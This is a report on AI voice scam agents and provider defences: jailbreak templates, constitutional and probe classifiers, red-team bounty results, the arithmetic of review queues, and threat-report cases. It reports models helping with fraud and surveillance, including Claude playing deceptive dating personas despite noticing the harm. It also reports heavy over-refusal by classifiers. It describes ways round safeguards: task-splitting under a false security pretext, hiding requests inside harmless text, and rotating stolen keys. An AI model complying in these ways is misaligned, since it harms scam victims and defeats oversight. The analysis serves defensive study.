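The researchers didn't run any calls without the template, so they can't say how much it contributed. Without it, GPT-4o might have refused every request involving a password, or only a few. GPT-4o did nearly half of the harmful work in AgentHarm without any template, so some of the nine scams might have succeeded anyway.

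The study also leaves out persuasion, as the researchers acknowledge. The victim in the test is credulous and hands over a password after brief reassurance, so the agent mostly has to hear it correctly and use it. The 36% is the success rate among people who have already been fooled. A real scammer would first have to find such people, so the success rate per call would be much lower.

A later study by Fred Heiding and colleagues tested whether people would go along with scam calls, which the earlier test had not done. According to Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026), the researchers played 4,100 US adults recordings of scam calls made by six commercial voice systems and by human callers. Across five scams, about 16.5% said that they would or might go along with the request. The figure was highest, at up to 36.1%, for a call from a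 supposed relative in trouble, but only 6.5% gave a definite yes to that call. Each step up the persuasiveness scale multiplied the odds of compliance by 2.58. How human the voice sounded made no separate difference.

Multiplying the 16.5% of people who comply by the agent's 36% success rate gives only a rough estimate that about 6% of calls would end in a theft. The 16.5% includes people who only said "maybe", and, as TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* points out, it measures what people said they would do. The participants were also judging recordings of somebody else's call. On the other hand, Help Net Security notes that a scammer who keeps a hesitant person on the line gets a second attempt, which the study didn't allow.

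Heiding's team also cut the models' refusals and disclaimers out of the recordings. This was sensible for measuring persuasion, but it removed one of the safeguards from the scam calls that participants heard. Neither study, then, measured how often a model's refusal would spoil a scam call.

### OpenAI's reply

BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported the Illinois study in early November 2024; Vumetric's *ChatGPT-4o can be used for autonomous voice-based scams* (2024) lists the story under 3 November. TechRadar's *Experts warn some ChatGPT models can be hacked to launch deepfake scams* quotes OpenAI's response to BleepingComputer. A spokesperson said that the company was constantly making ChatGPT better at stopping attempts to trick it, and that its newest model, o1, was its safest yet, "significantly outperforming previous models in resisting deliberate attempts to generate unsafe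 content". OpenAI also welcomed the research.

The claim about o1 did little to answer the study. The researchers had used the Realtime API, whose voice features ran on a version of GPT-4o at launch. OpenAI planned to add a smaller GPT-4o model, but developers could not choose o1 for voice. So o1's resistance to jailbreaks did not protect someone who received a scam call from a GPT-4o agent. The claim was also about generating unsafe content, whereas the agents had caused harm by filling in forms.

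In the passages that TechRadar quotes, OpenAI doesn't mention monitoring or human review, the safeguards it had put first in its own announcement a month earlier. A reply about those would have been more informative, since OpenAI could have checked its logs and the researchers could not. (TechRadar also misreports the study's costs as $0.75 to $2.51 per success. The lowest was $0.12.)

The reply can be read more generously as a forecast that better reasoning would eventually make voice agents harder to jailbreak. The first chance to test this came in May 2026, a year and a half after the reply, when OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, which *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) calls the company's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning". OpenAI reported gains in audio reasoning and in following instructions but gave no figure for resistance to jailbreaks. The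 developer chooses how much the model reasons, from minimal to extra high, and the default is low, to keep conversations quick. An abusive developer has no reason to pay for more. It isn't clear that more reasoning would help the victim anyway, because it had little effect on the decision to refuse in the open models that Ri and colleagues studied.

### The API's safeguards since 2024

The most important change for phone scams is that OpenAI now says it can end a session. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025), which marked the end of the beta on 28 August, describes "active classifiers" over sessions and says that OpenAI can halt certain conversations if it detects a violation of its harmful content guidelines. OpenAI doesn't say when it began doing this. The announcement doesn't repeat the promise of human review, though it refers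 readers to the 2024 post for more on OpenAI's approach to safety.

Halting the session could have stopped the 183-second bank transfer, but whether it would have depends on details that OpenAI leaves out, including which violations count, how long detection takes and how often it works. "Harmful content" describes a threat or a sexual remark more easily than a polite request for a passcode. The Decoder's *OpenAI's real-time API picks up laughter, accents, and switches languages* suggested that, given the history of language model security, developers shouldn't rely on this safeguard alone, but an abusive developer won't add others.

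Many of the 2024 agents' failures came from misheard passwords and clumsy web navigation, and the same release improved related abilities. OpenAI reported that the new model, gpt-realtime, scored 66.5% on a test of tool use, up from 49.7% for its predecessor, and recognised strings of letters and digits more accurately in several languages. The release also added direct support for phone calls. Fang and colleagues expected agents to improve and called their results a lower bound on what later agents could do. This seems right about capability, but the rate of successful abuse could still fall below what they measured, because the safeguards changed too.

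OpenAI also added a way for developers to connect a session to remote tool servers through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI's service makes these tool calls itself, so it can see them and could check them before they go out. The example in the announcement connects an agent to the payment company Stripe and sets the tools to run without anyone's approval. But developers can still run their own tools, as the Illinois researchers did with their browser.

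OpenAI said in 2025 that the API used preset voices to help prevent impersonation. This makes it harder to clone a relative's voice, but it would not have affected the Illinois agents, which impersonated institutions, because people don't know what a bank's fraud department should sound like. The GPT-Realtime-2 announcement repeats the statements about classifiers, deception and disclosure but leaves out the one about preset voices. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* introduced a newer model that supports custom voices, so the earlier protection is at least weaker.

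GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time, had come to ChatGPT two months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) is its fullest description of live voice checks. Automated systems check inputs and outputs during the conversation. They can steer or interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. OpenAI also applies the monitoring, review and enforcement it uses for its text models. Red-teamers tested the model's own training with these outer protections switched off, in categories that included scams and manipulation. OpenAI says later rounds of testing showed its fixes to be robust, but it publishes no success rate for scams.

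These tests concern ChatGPT, where the person speaking to the model is also the one who might misuse it. One set uses real audio from ChatGPT users, and another uses synthetic speech designed to probe the limits of OpenAI's policies. In a phone scam, the person speaking is the victim, who says nothing malicious. The malicious text is in the developer's instructions, along with any jailbreak template. A voice model could therefore do well on these evaluations and still follow a fraudulent developer's instructions.

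GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation and passes harder reasoning and tool use to a second model. In ChatGPT, the second model is one of OpenAI's, and the company says that the delegated work reflects its safety training. In the API, the developer chooses the second model, which can be OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to ilSoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia le API per le conversazioni vocali con GPT-Live-1* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 开放 GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026) reports the same for GPT-Live-1.1, the updated version that reached developers in November.

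If the Illinois agents had worked this way, GPT-4o could have done the talking while an open model with weaker refusals operated the bank's website. OpenAI's voice model could refuse to ask for the password, and would still hear it. But the tool calls might go to another company's servers or the developer's own computer, so OpenAI would see only the part of the task that took place in the conversation. A jailbreak template might also need to work on only one of the two models, if the other rarely refuses.

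OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a system card for GPT-Live-1.1. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* relays another site's reading of the card, according to which the API version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, while the ChatGPT version became significantly worse in four sensitive ones. If this is accurate, safety results for one version of a voice model don't carry over to the other, even when the two share a name. An active session costs $0.05 a minute, so the voice part of a three-minute call now costs about 15 cents, with the second model billed separately.

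### Later studies of AI scam callers

No published study seems to have repeated the Illinois experiment on a newer OpenAI voice model. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in phone scams, describes the closest work, two systems that cover other parts of the problem. ViKing, by Figueiredo and colleagues, addresses the persuasion that Fang and colleagues left out. It joined a language model to speech software and phone lines, and in controlled experiments it extracted sensitive information from people at substantial rates. ScamAgent, by Badhe, addresses refusal. It kept track of long conversations, split malicious goals into smaller parts and got past safeguards that work on individual prompts. The study doesn't mention either system completing a theft on a live website.

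Repeating the test would be harder now, because an outside team would need OpenAI's permission under its ban on unsolicited safety testing. The Illinois researchers also withheld their agents to keep them from scammers and give providers time to build defences. Another team would have to write its own agents and choose its own template. If its success rate were lower, it would need runs without the template to tell whether the model, the classifiers or a weaker template was responsible.

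## Tests of classifiers and the arithmetic of human review

The Illinois researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI's monitoring had noticed their scam calls. A provider can learn much more about its own checks, because it can pay people to attack them and run them on real traffic. Anthropic has published detailed results from such tests of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers in those tests wanted written answers from a chatbot, so the results only partly apply to agents.

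### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two classifiers to guard a Claude model. One checks the customer's input before the model answers, and the other checks the answer while the model writes it. A "constitution" written in ordinary language lists what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and household products, and blocks help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals.

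To turn the rules into training examples, the researchers had a model without safety training write harmful and harmless requests and answer them. They translated and paraphrased the examples, combined some with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added ordinary harmless requests so that the classifiers would mistake fewer harmless requests for harmful ones. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples.

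The output classifier has to decide before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, given only the part written so far:

*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = P( whole answer harmful | tokens 1 to *t* )

The software stops the answer at the first token where *p*<sub>*t*</sub> passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts honest customers more often.

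Stopping an answer also depends on the software around the classifier. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as if one attacker had defeated the whole system. That many tokens is roughly a paragraph of chat, but it could also be a complete tool call, so a provider serving agents would need to hold back each call until the classifier has checked it.

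### Red-teamers against a prototype

Anthropic recruited its attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying people to find security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying to find one, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

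The participants sent in 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that the model gives without safeguards. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

However, this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The result shows that classifiers can withstand thousands of hours of attack if their maker accepts a very high rate of wrong refusals.

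The researchers also ran a sample of the participants' prompts against several set-ups. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because many participants had reworded the questions until the answers were no longer dangerous. Safety training lowered this only slightly, to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

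Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that a company could realistically use, focused on chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The researchers had removed attempts that failed even on a model without safety training, so the 86% applies to strong attacks, not typical ones.

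The version that used less compute refused an extra 0.38% of claude.ai conversations, or 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Wrong refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a student who asks one is much more likely to be refused by mistake than someone who asks for a recipe.

### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic's later tests exposed in this design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the input classifier failed to detect it. Others had the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier couldn't interpret because it didn't receive the question.

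These disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The jailbreak template in AgentHarm barely reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability, but it only had to get past the model's own refusals.

To fix the weaknesses, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This cost 50% more to run, so they put a small, cheap classifier in front to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the signals that the model produces internally as it writes:

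*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = σ( *w* · ψ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b* )

Here ψ<sub>*t*</sub> is a list of numbers that describes the model's internal state at token *t*, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. The probe adds very little computation because it reuses the internal state that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open Google model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

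The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
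| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large fall in compute is the study's strongest result. The rate of wrong refusals improved less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they rebuilt the 2025 design, its rate was only 0.073%.

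The gain in security is also uncertain because serious jailbreaks are rare. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce three or four on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also differed in other ways, including the questions, the payments and the Claude model being protected.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The paid red-teamers didn't find one for the third design in the table either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Hours of attack are therefore hard to compare unless the attackers have similar skills.

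An exchange classifier should suit agents better than one that reads each message alone, because a tool call that opens a bank's website is hard to judge without the conversation around it. According to *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 article on jailbreaks, OpenAI is developing classifiers that, like the probe, monitor a model's internal signals, and that can interrupt an answer or block a tool call.

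### How long experts need

Outside testers have also measured how long it takes to defeat a provider's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which is probably the same comparison.

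The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Needing seven hours of an expert's time is an obstacle to a casual abuser but not to a determined group. Once someone has found a template, others can reuse it in seconds. Davies also reported that a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so providers have to work on safeguards separately.

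By July 2026, some systems could completely withstand the cheaper attacks. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety nonprofit FAR.AI reported running 1,500 attacks against each of four models, using combinations of publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity.

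| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The zeros are consistent with the institute's findings, because FAR.AI used known techniques, while the institute's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI also tested each system as a whole, so the results don't show how much the model's refusals and the classifiers each contributed. FAR.AI points out that an abuser stopped by one company can try another company's model.

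Newer models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing against a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance. Over 50 independent attempts, a 1.4% chance would grow to about 51%, though the provider would also be more likely to notice that many attempts. According to the iAfrica report *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker found that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

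### Learning from the first few examples

No classifier catches every new jailbreak, so it matters how fast a provider can respond when one appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence could learn to recognise a whole family of jailbreaks from a few observed examples. Their most successful method trained a separate guard model on those examples and on similar attacks generated from them. This substantially reduced the success of both the observed kinds of jailbreak and unfamiliar ones, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

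The generated attacks were important because a guard model trained on only one wording of an attack may learn to recognise only that wording. The method is therefore promising against jailbreak templates, which people reuse and reword. It works alongside the weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues tried.

However, the provider must first notice an example. If a template gets past both the model and the classifier, the provider may learn of it only from a reviewer, an outside researcher or a victim. Human review is valuable even when it is too slow to stop an abuser, because one confirmed case can help block thousands of later requests.

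### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Providers also have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and they often disagree with the people who report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave and a co-author argue that companies have an incentive to play down reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several companies, so he has direct experience but also an interest in the outcome. Governments also have to decide which jailbreaks to prioritize, as the June 2026 order against Fable 5 showed.

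In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the first version of a common scale for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattacks. The scale rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
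|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

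The first two criteria measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how high or low the rating can go. A jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new therefore cannot get a high rating, however easy it is to use.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic had published a similar draft in early July. The draft adds four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates how the rating depends on the date with a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no tool could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero.

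A public jailbreak template that works on many tasks would score highly on scope, deployment and discovery. Its overall rating would depend on whether the model lets attackers do anything they can't already do elsewhere. That rating makes sense for deciding which cyber jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be a poor measure of the danger from fraud. People have made scam calls for decades, so an agent that makes them gives criminals no new ability, but it is dangerous because it can make thousands of them cheaply.

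The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### Weapons and hacking, but less for fraud

The tests of Constitutional Classifiers covered weapons only. Anthropic also runs cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5. According to its post on them, they are meant to block ransomware, malware and attacks on power or water systems. They also block much legitimate security work, such as breaking into a client's systems to test their defences, until Anthropic can better confirm who its customers are. The company deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

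These cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element. They also don't cover stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, solving CAPTCHAs, or general financial crime. Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of these activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which classifiers apply to fraud or how well they work. For example, the rules prohibit an email that tricks someone into installing malware but leave a phone call that tricks someone into reading out a passcode to some other safeguard.

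One reason for the difference is that a scam call can pass for customer service, whereas instructions for purifying a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. If Anthropic applied a wide safety margin to fraud, it would block a lot of ordinary customer service, perhaps including the furniture shop's refunds.

Weapons projects also give a classifier more chances to stop an attacker. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a many-step process where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten steps and needs a detailed answer every time, the chance of getting them all is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. A scammer may need only one or two usable answers, so the same classifier would give much less protection against scams.

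The UK institute's tests suggest that companies have put more effort into preventing some kinds of misuse than others. Davies reported that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

### A day's flags

Even an accurate classifier can produce more flags than people can read. Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are abusive. If its classifier catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 90 abusive requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

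The classifier flags 90 abusive requests and about 10,000 harmless ones a day. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each, the work takes about 505 hours, which would require 63 people working eight hours each without a break. More than 99% of the requests they read would be harmless.

Two measures describe this result. Recall is the share of abusive requests that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct:

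recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

precision = 90 / 10,090 = 0.9%

Precision is low because abuse is so rare. If *a* is the share of requests that are abusive, *r* is the recall and *f* is the rate of false flags, then

precision = *ar* / ( *ar* + (1 − *a*)*f* )

If ten times as many requests were abusive, the same classifier's precision would rise to about 8%. To work out its own precision, a provider therefore needs to know how common abuse is in its real traffic, which it can't learn from a test set in which half the examples are attacks. No provider can know this rate exactly, because some abuse goes undetected.

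Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 5,000 requests a day in the invented example, but Cunningham and colleagues also don't say how many of the flagged requests were abusive. They measured the flag rate by running the system in the background. In live use, it would block flagged answers without waiting for a reviewer.

### Adding a second classifier

If the provider sends all 10,090 flags through a second classifier that keeps 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real flags and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of these 186 flags are real, and reviewers can read them in about nine hours. But overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second classifier wrongly clears four or five abusive requests.

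This improvement depends on the two classifiers making independent mistakes. The second might wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary requests, but the harmless requests it receives are ones the first has already wrongly flagged, such as a novelist's questions about poison or a security company's tests. If the second classifier wrongly flags 30% of these, about 3,000 false flags remain, reviewers need about 154 hours, and precision is below 3%.

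Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a linear probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. When they compared how classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts, the probe's rankings agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It makes sense that their mistakes would differ, because the probe uses the model's internal signals while the other classifier uses text. But the researchers measured this on attacks, and the reviewers' workload depends on mistakes about harmless requests.

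Anthropic's live traffic gives a rough check on the example's invented 1%. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on were flagged. But the probe is far less strict than the example's first classifier, so many of those exchanges were probably easy to clear. Two strict classifiers in a row would probably do worse.

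### Fast agents and patterns across requests

Even with a shorter queue, human review is too slow to stop an agent that can finish a bank transfer in about three minutes, like the one in the Illinois test. Software has to stop the agent first, and a person can then decide whether the software was right.

Staff can still do work that the software cannot, such as correcting mistaken suspensions, recognising new jailbreaks to train the classifiers on, and deciding whether to close an account.

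Looking at accounts instead of single requests can make both the software and the reviewers much more effective. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 developers each send 1,000 of the 10 million daily requests, and one of them runs a phone scam. Because scam calls sound like customer service, the classifier flags only 2% of this developer's requests, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else's.

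This classifier is nearly useless for detecting the scam from single requests. But it flags an honest developer once a day on average and the scammer 20 times. If the provider acts on any account with at least ten flags in a day, it catches the scammer on more than 99% of days. If false flags were random, an honest developer among the 10,000 accounts would reach ten flags in a day about once every two and a half years. Reviewers would then examine about one account a day instead of thousands of requests.

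In practice, some honest businesses trigger false flags all the time, so the errors aren't random. A bank's fraud helpline regularly discusses passcodes, and a security company asks about malware. These accounts would cross the threshold repeatedly, and a human reviewer is useful for them because one careful look at the business could settle the question for months.

In this example, software could also stop a fast agent, but only if it counted flags as they arrived and suspended the account without waiting for a person. The scammer's tenth flag would come after about 500 requests, or 19 bank calls of the length the Illinois researchers recorded. If the agent made its calls one at a time, this would take about an hour. If it made 100 calls at once, the tenth flag would come after about 35 seconds, before any of the transfers had gone through.

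This only works if the provider can connect the requests, which OpenAI's systems don't do under ordinary Zero Data Retention. An abuser can also spread the work across accounts, and five bank calls from one account would produce two or three flags on average, well below the threshold.

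## What providers and users report from services in use

Abusers spread their work across accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's written reasoning, which then helped train Alibaba's own models. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day.

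OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on some of the abuse they catch, and these are the main public evidence of how refusals, monitoring and bans work against real customers. The companies choose which cases to include, though. Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and new, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". The reports are therefore unlikely to cover a fraudster who pastes in a jailbreak template from a public website, even if many people do this.

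### What the companies count

| Company | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2024 to October 2025 | Over 40 | Networks that broke its usage policies and that it disrupted and reported |
| Anthropic | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 | Accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules and then analysed |
| Anthropic | February to September 2026 | 7 | Chinese AI labs whose covert copying of Claude it disrupted |
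| Anthropic | Two weeks in April 2026 | About 2.36 million | Messages from AI personas in one network of deceptive dating apps |
| Anthropic | 30 days in 2026 | About 35 | Research efforts linked to hostile states' institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Without a total for all traffic, none of these counts gives a rate of abuse or detection. Anthropic's 832 bans amount to about two a day, which may reflect how hard the company looked more than how many abusers it had. Either more abuse or better detection could double the number next year. Accounts are also a poor unit for measuring abuse, since the Alibaba campaign alone used four times as many as the 832 banned.

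A count of zero is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and points to their safeguards. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months its report covers, and the Mythos models aren't available to the general public. Some abusers may also have stayed with older models because the newer ones blocked them.

### How companies find out

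Some investigations start with a tip from outside the provider. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that it began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. The network had used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police.

Outside evidence also helps to show who is behind an account, and a classifier that checks one request at a time would not have it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity matched hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already written about. The address used to register one of the accounts had also reportedly sent phishing emails. In another case, OpenAI (2025) linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

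Most of these OpenAI cases involve ChatGPT, where the company runs the whole product. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. OpenAI could not see what that code did afterwards. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI report on romance scams and fake legal services, and mentions API access as well as ChatGPT. Anthropic's cases are more informative about agents because many of them involve the API or Claude Code.

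The table gives the access route and the duration in six of Anthropic's cases.

| Case | Access to Claude | Time reported | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage | Claude Code | Ten days of investigation after detection | Banned accounts, warned targets, improved classifiers |
| Data theft and extortion | A victim's stolen API key, among other access | About three weeks on one key | Banned accounts, contacted victims and authorities |
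| Attacks on European political groups | Stolen API keys | A month | Disrupted the campaign |
| Deceptive dating apps | API accounts obtained through resellers | At least two weeks | Banned accounts, alerted other AI companies |
| Platform for life scientists | Resellers and zero data retention services | Back within days of the first bans | Banned accounts, had relay networks taken down |
| Bird flu research | Claude, through rented US servers | Several weeks | Banned the account |

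These operations lasted far longer than the three-minute bank transfer in the Illinois test. Selection explains part of the difference, since investigators are more likely to notice an operation that runs for weeks. Someone who makes ten scam calls from a new account and then abandons it may never appear in a threat report.

### A pretext that got past refusals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a detailed account of how abusers got an agent to cooperate. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

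The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and no instance saw the whole plan.

Here, the request itself looked less harmful, whereas a jailbreak template makes a model ignore a request's harmfulness. Training a model to refuse more firmly might not help much, because honest security testers say the same things and want the same tasks done. A monitor that can connect the requests has a better chance of catching such an attack, and Anthropic says this one was eventually detected because it was sustained.

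Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active by then. Its investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them, so some accounts may have kept working for part of that time.

Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

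### Reusable text in real traffic

The threat reports contain few classic jailbreak templates, but some abusers reused fixed text in a similar way. A local state security bureau in China used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. Its staff manual described the procedure and included a prompt employees could copy, which told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

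In a linked case, Claude refused to process a weekly report on suppressing unrest. When the user prompted it again, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. Anthropic says its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases, and that in one of them Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

Claude's refusals also depended on how a request described the work. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies asked Claude to profile people and to build surveillance software. It refused the explicit profiling requests but complied with many of the software requests. A request to build a browser extension that collects user data can look like ordinary programming.

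The closest match to a deliberate search for a template comes from the AI labs that copied Claude. Anthropic normally keeps Claude's full reasoning from users, and these labs wanted it as training material. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the lab still went on to run a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. Alibaba's operators added one fixed prompt to every request. These labs weren't seeking help with a crime, so their success doesn't show how well a template would work for fraud.

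### An abusive developer who needed no jailbreak

The dating apps are the clearest case of a developer who was the abuser from the start. A studio in China built more than 20 apps and advertised the people on them as human, but Claude wrote the messages for about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep matching and talking. The studio hired real people for video calls, which made the other profiles more believable.

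The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and the fraud wasn't visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, its reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude still answered as the persona. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same failure in the laboratory, where a model identified a risk and then went ahead.

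Refusing openly malicious requests more often would have made little difference here. Anthropic says it found many of the accounts through their links to networks of resellers, which buy access in bulk under false identities and sell it on. It says it often disrupts such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. A provider may therefore catch a fraudulent developer through payment or registration data even when the content of the requests looks normal.

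### Abuse on somebody else's account

Criminals also take over honest customers' accounts. Anthropic reports that data thieves with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion gang stole API keys from companies they broke into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated among the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

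Stolen keys weaken account-level monitoring. If the scammer in the earlier invented example spread the 20 daily flags evenly over ten stolen keys, each account would get only two a day. The thief also pays nothing for the usage.

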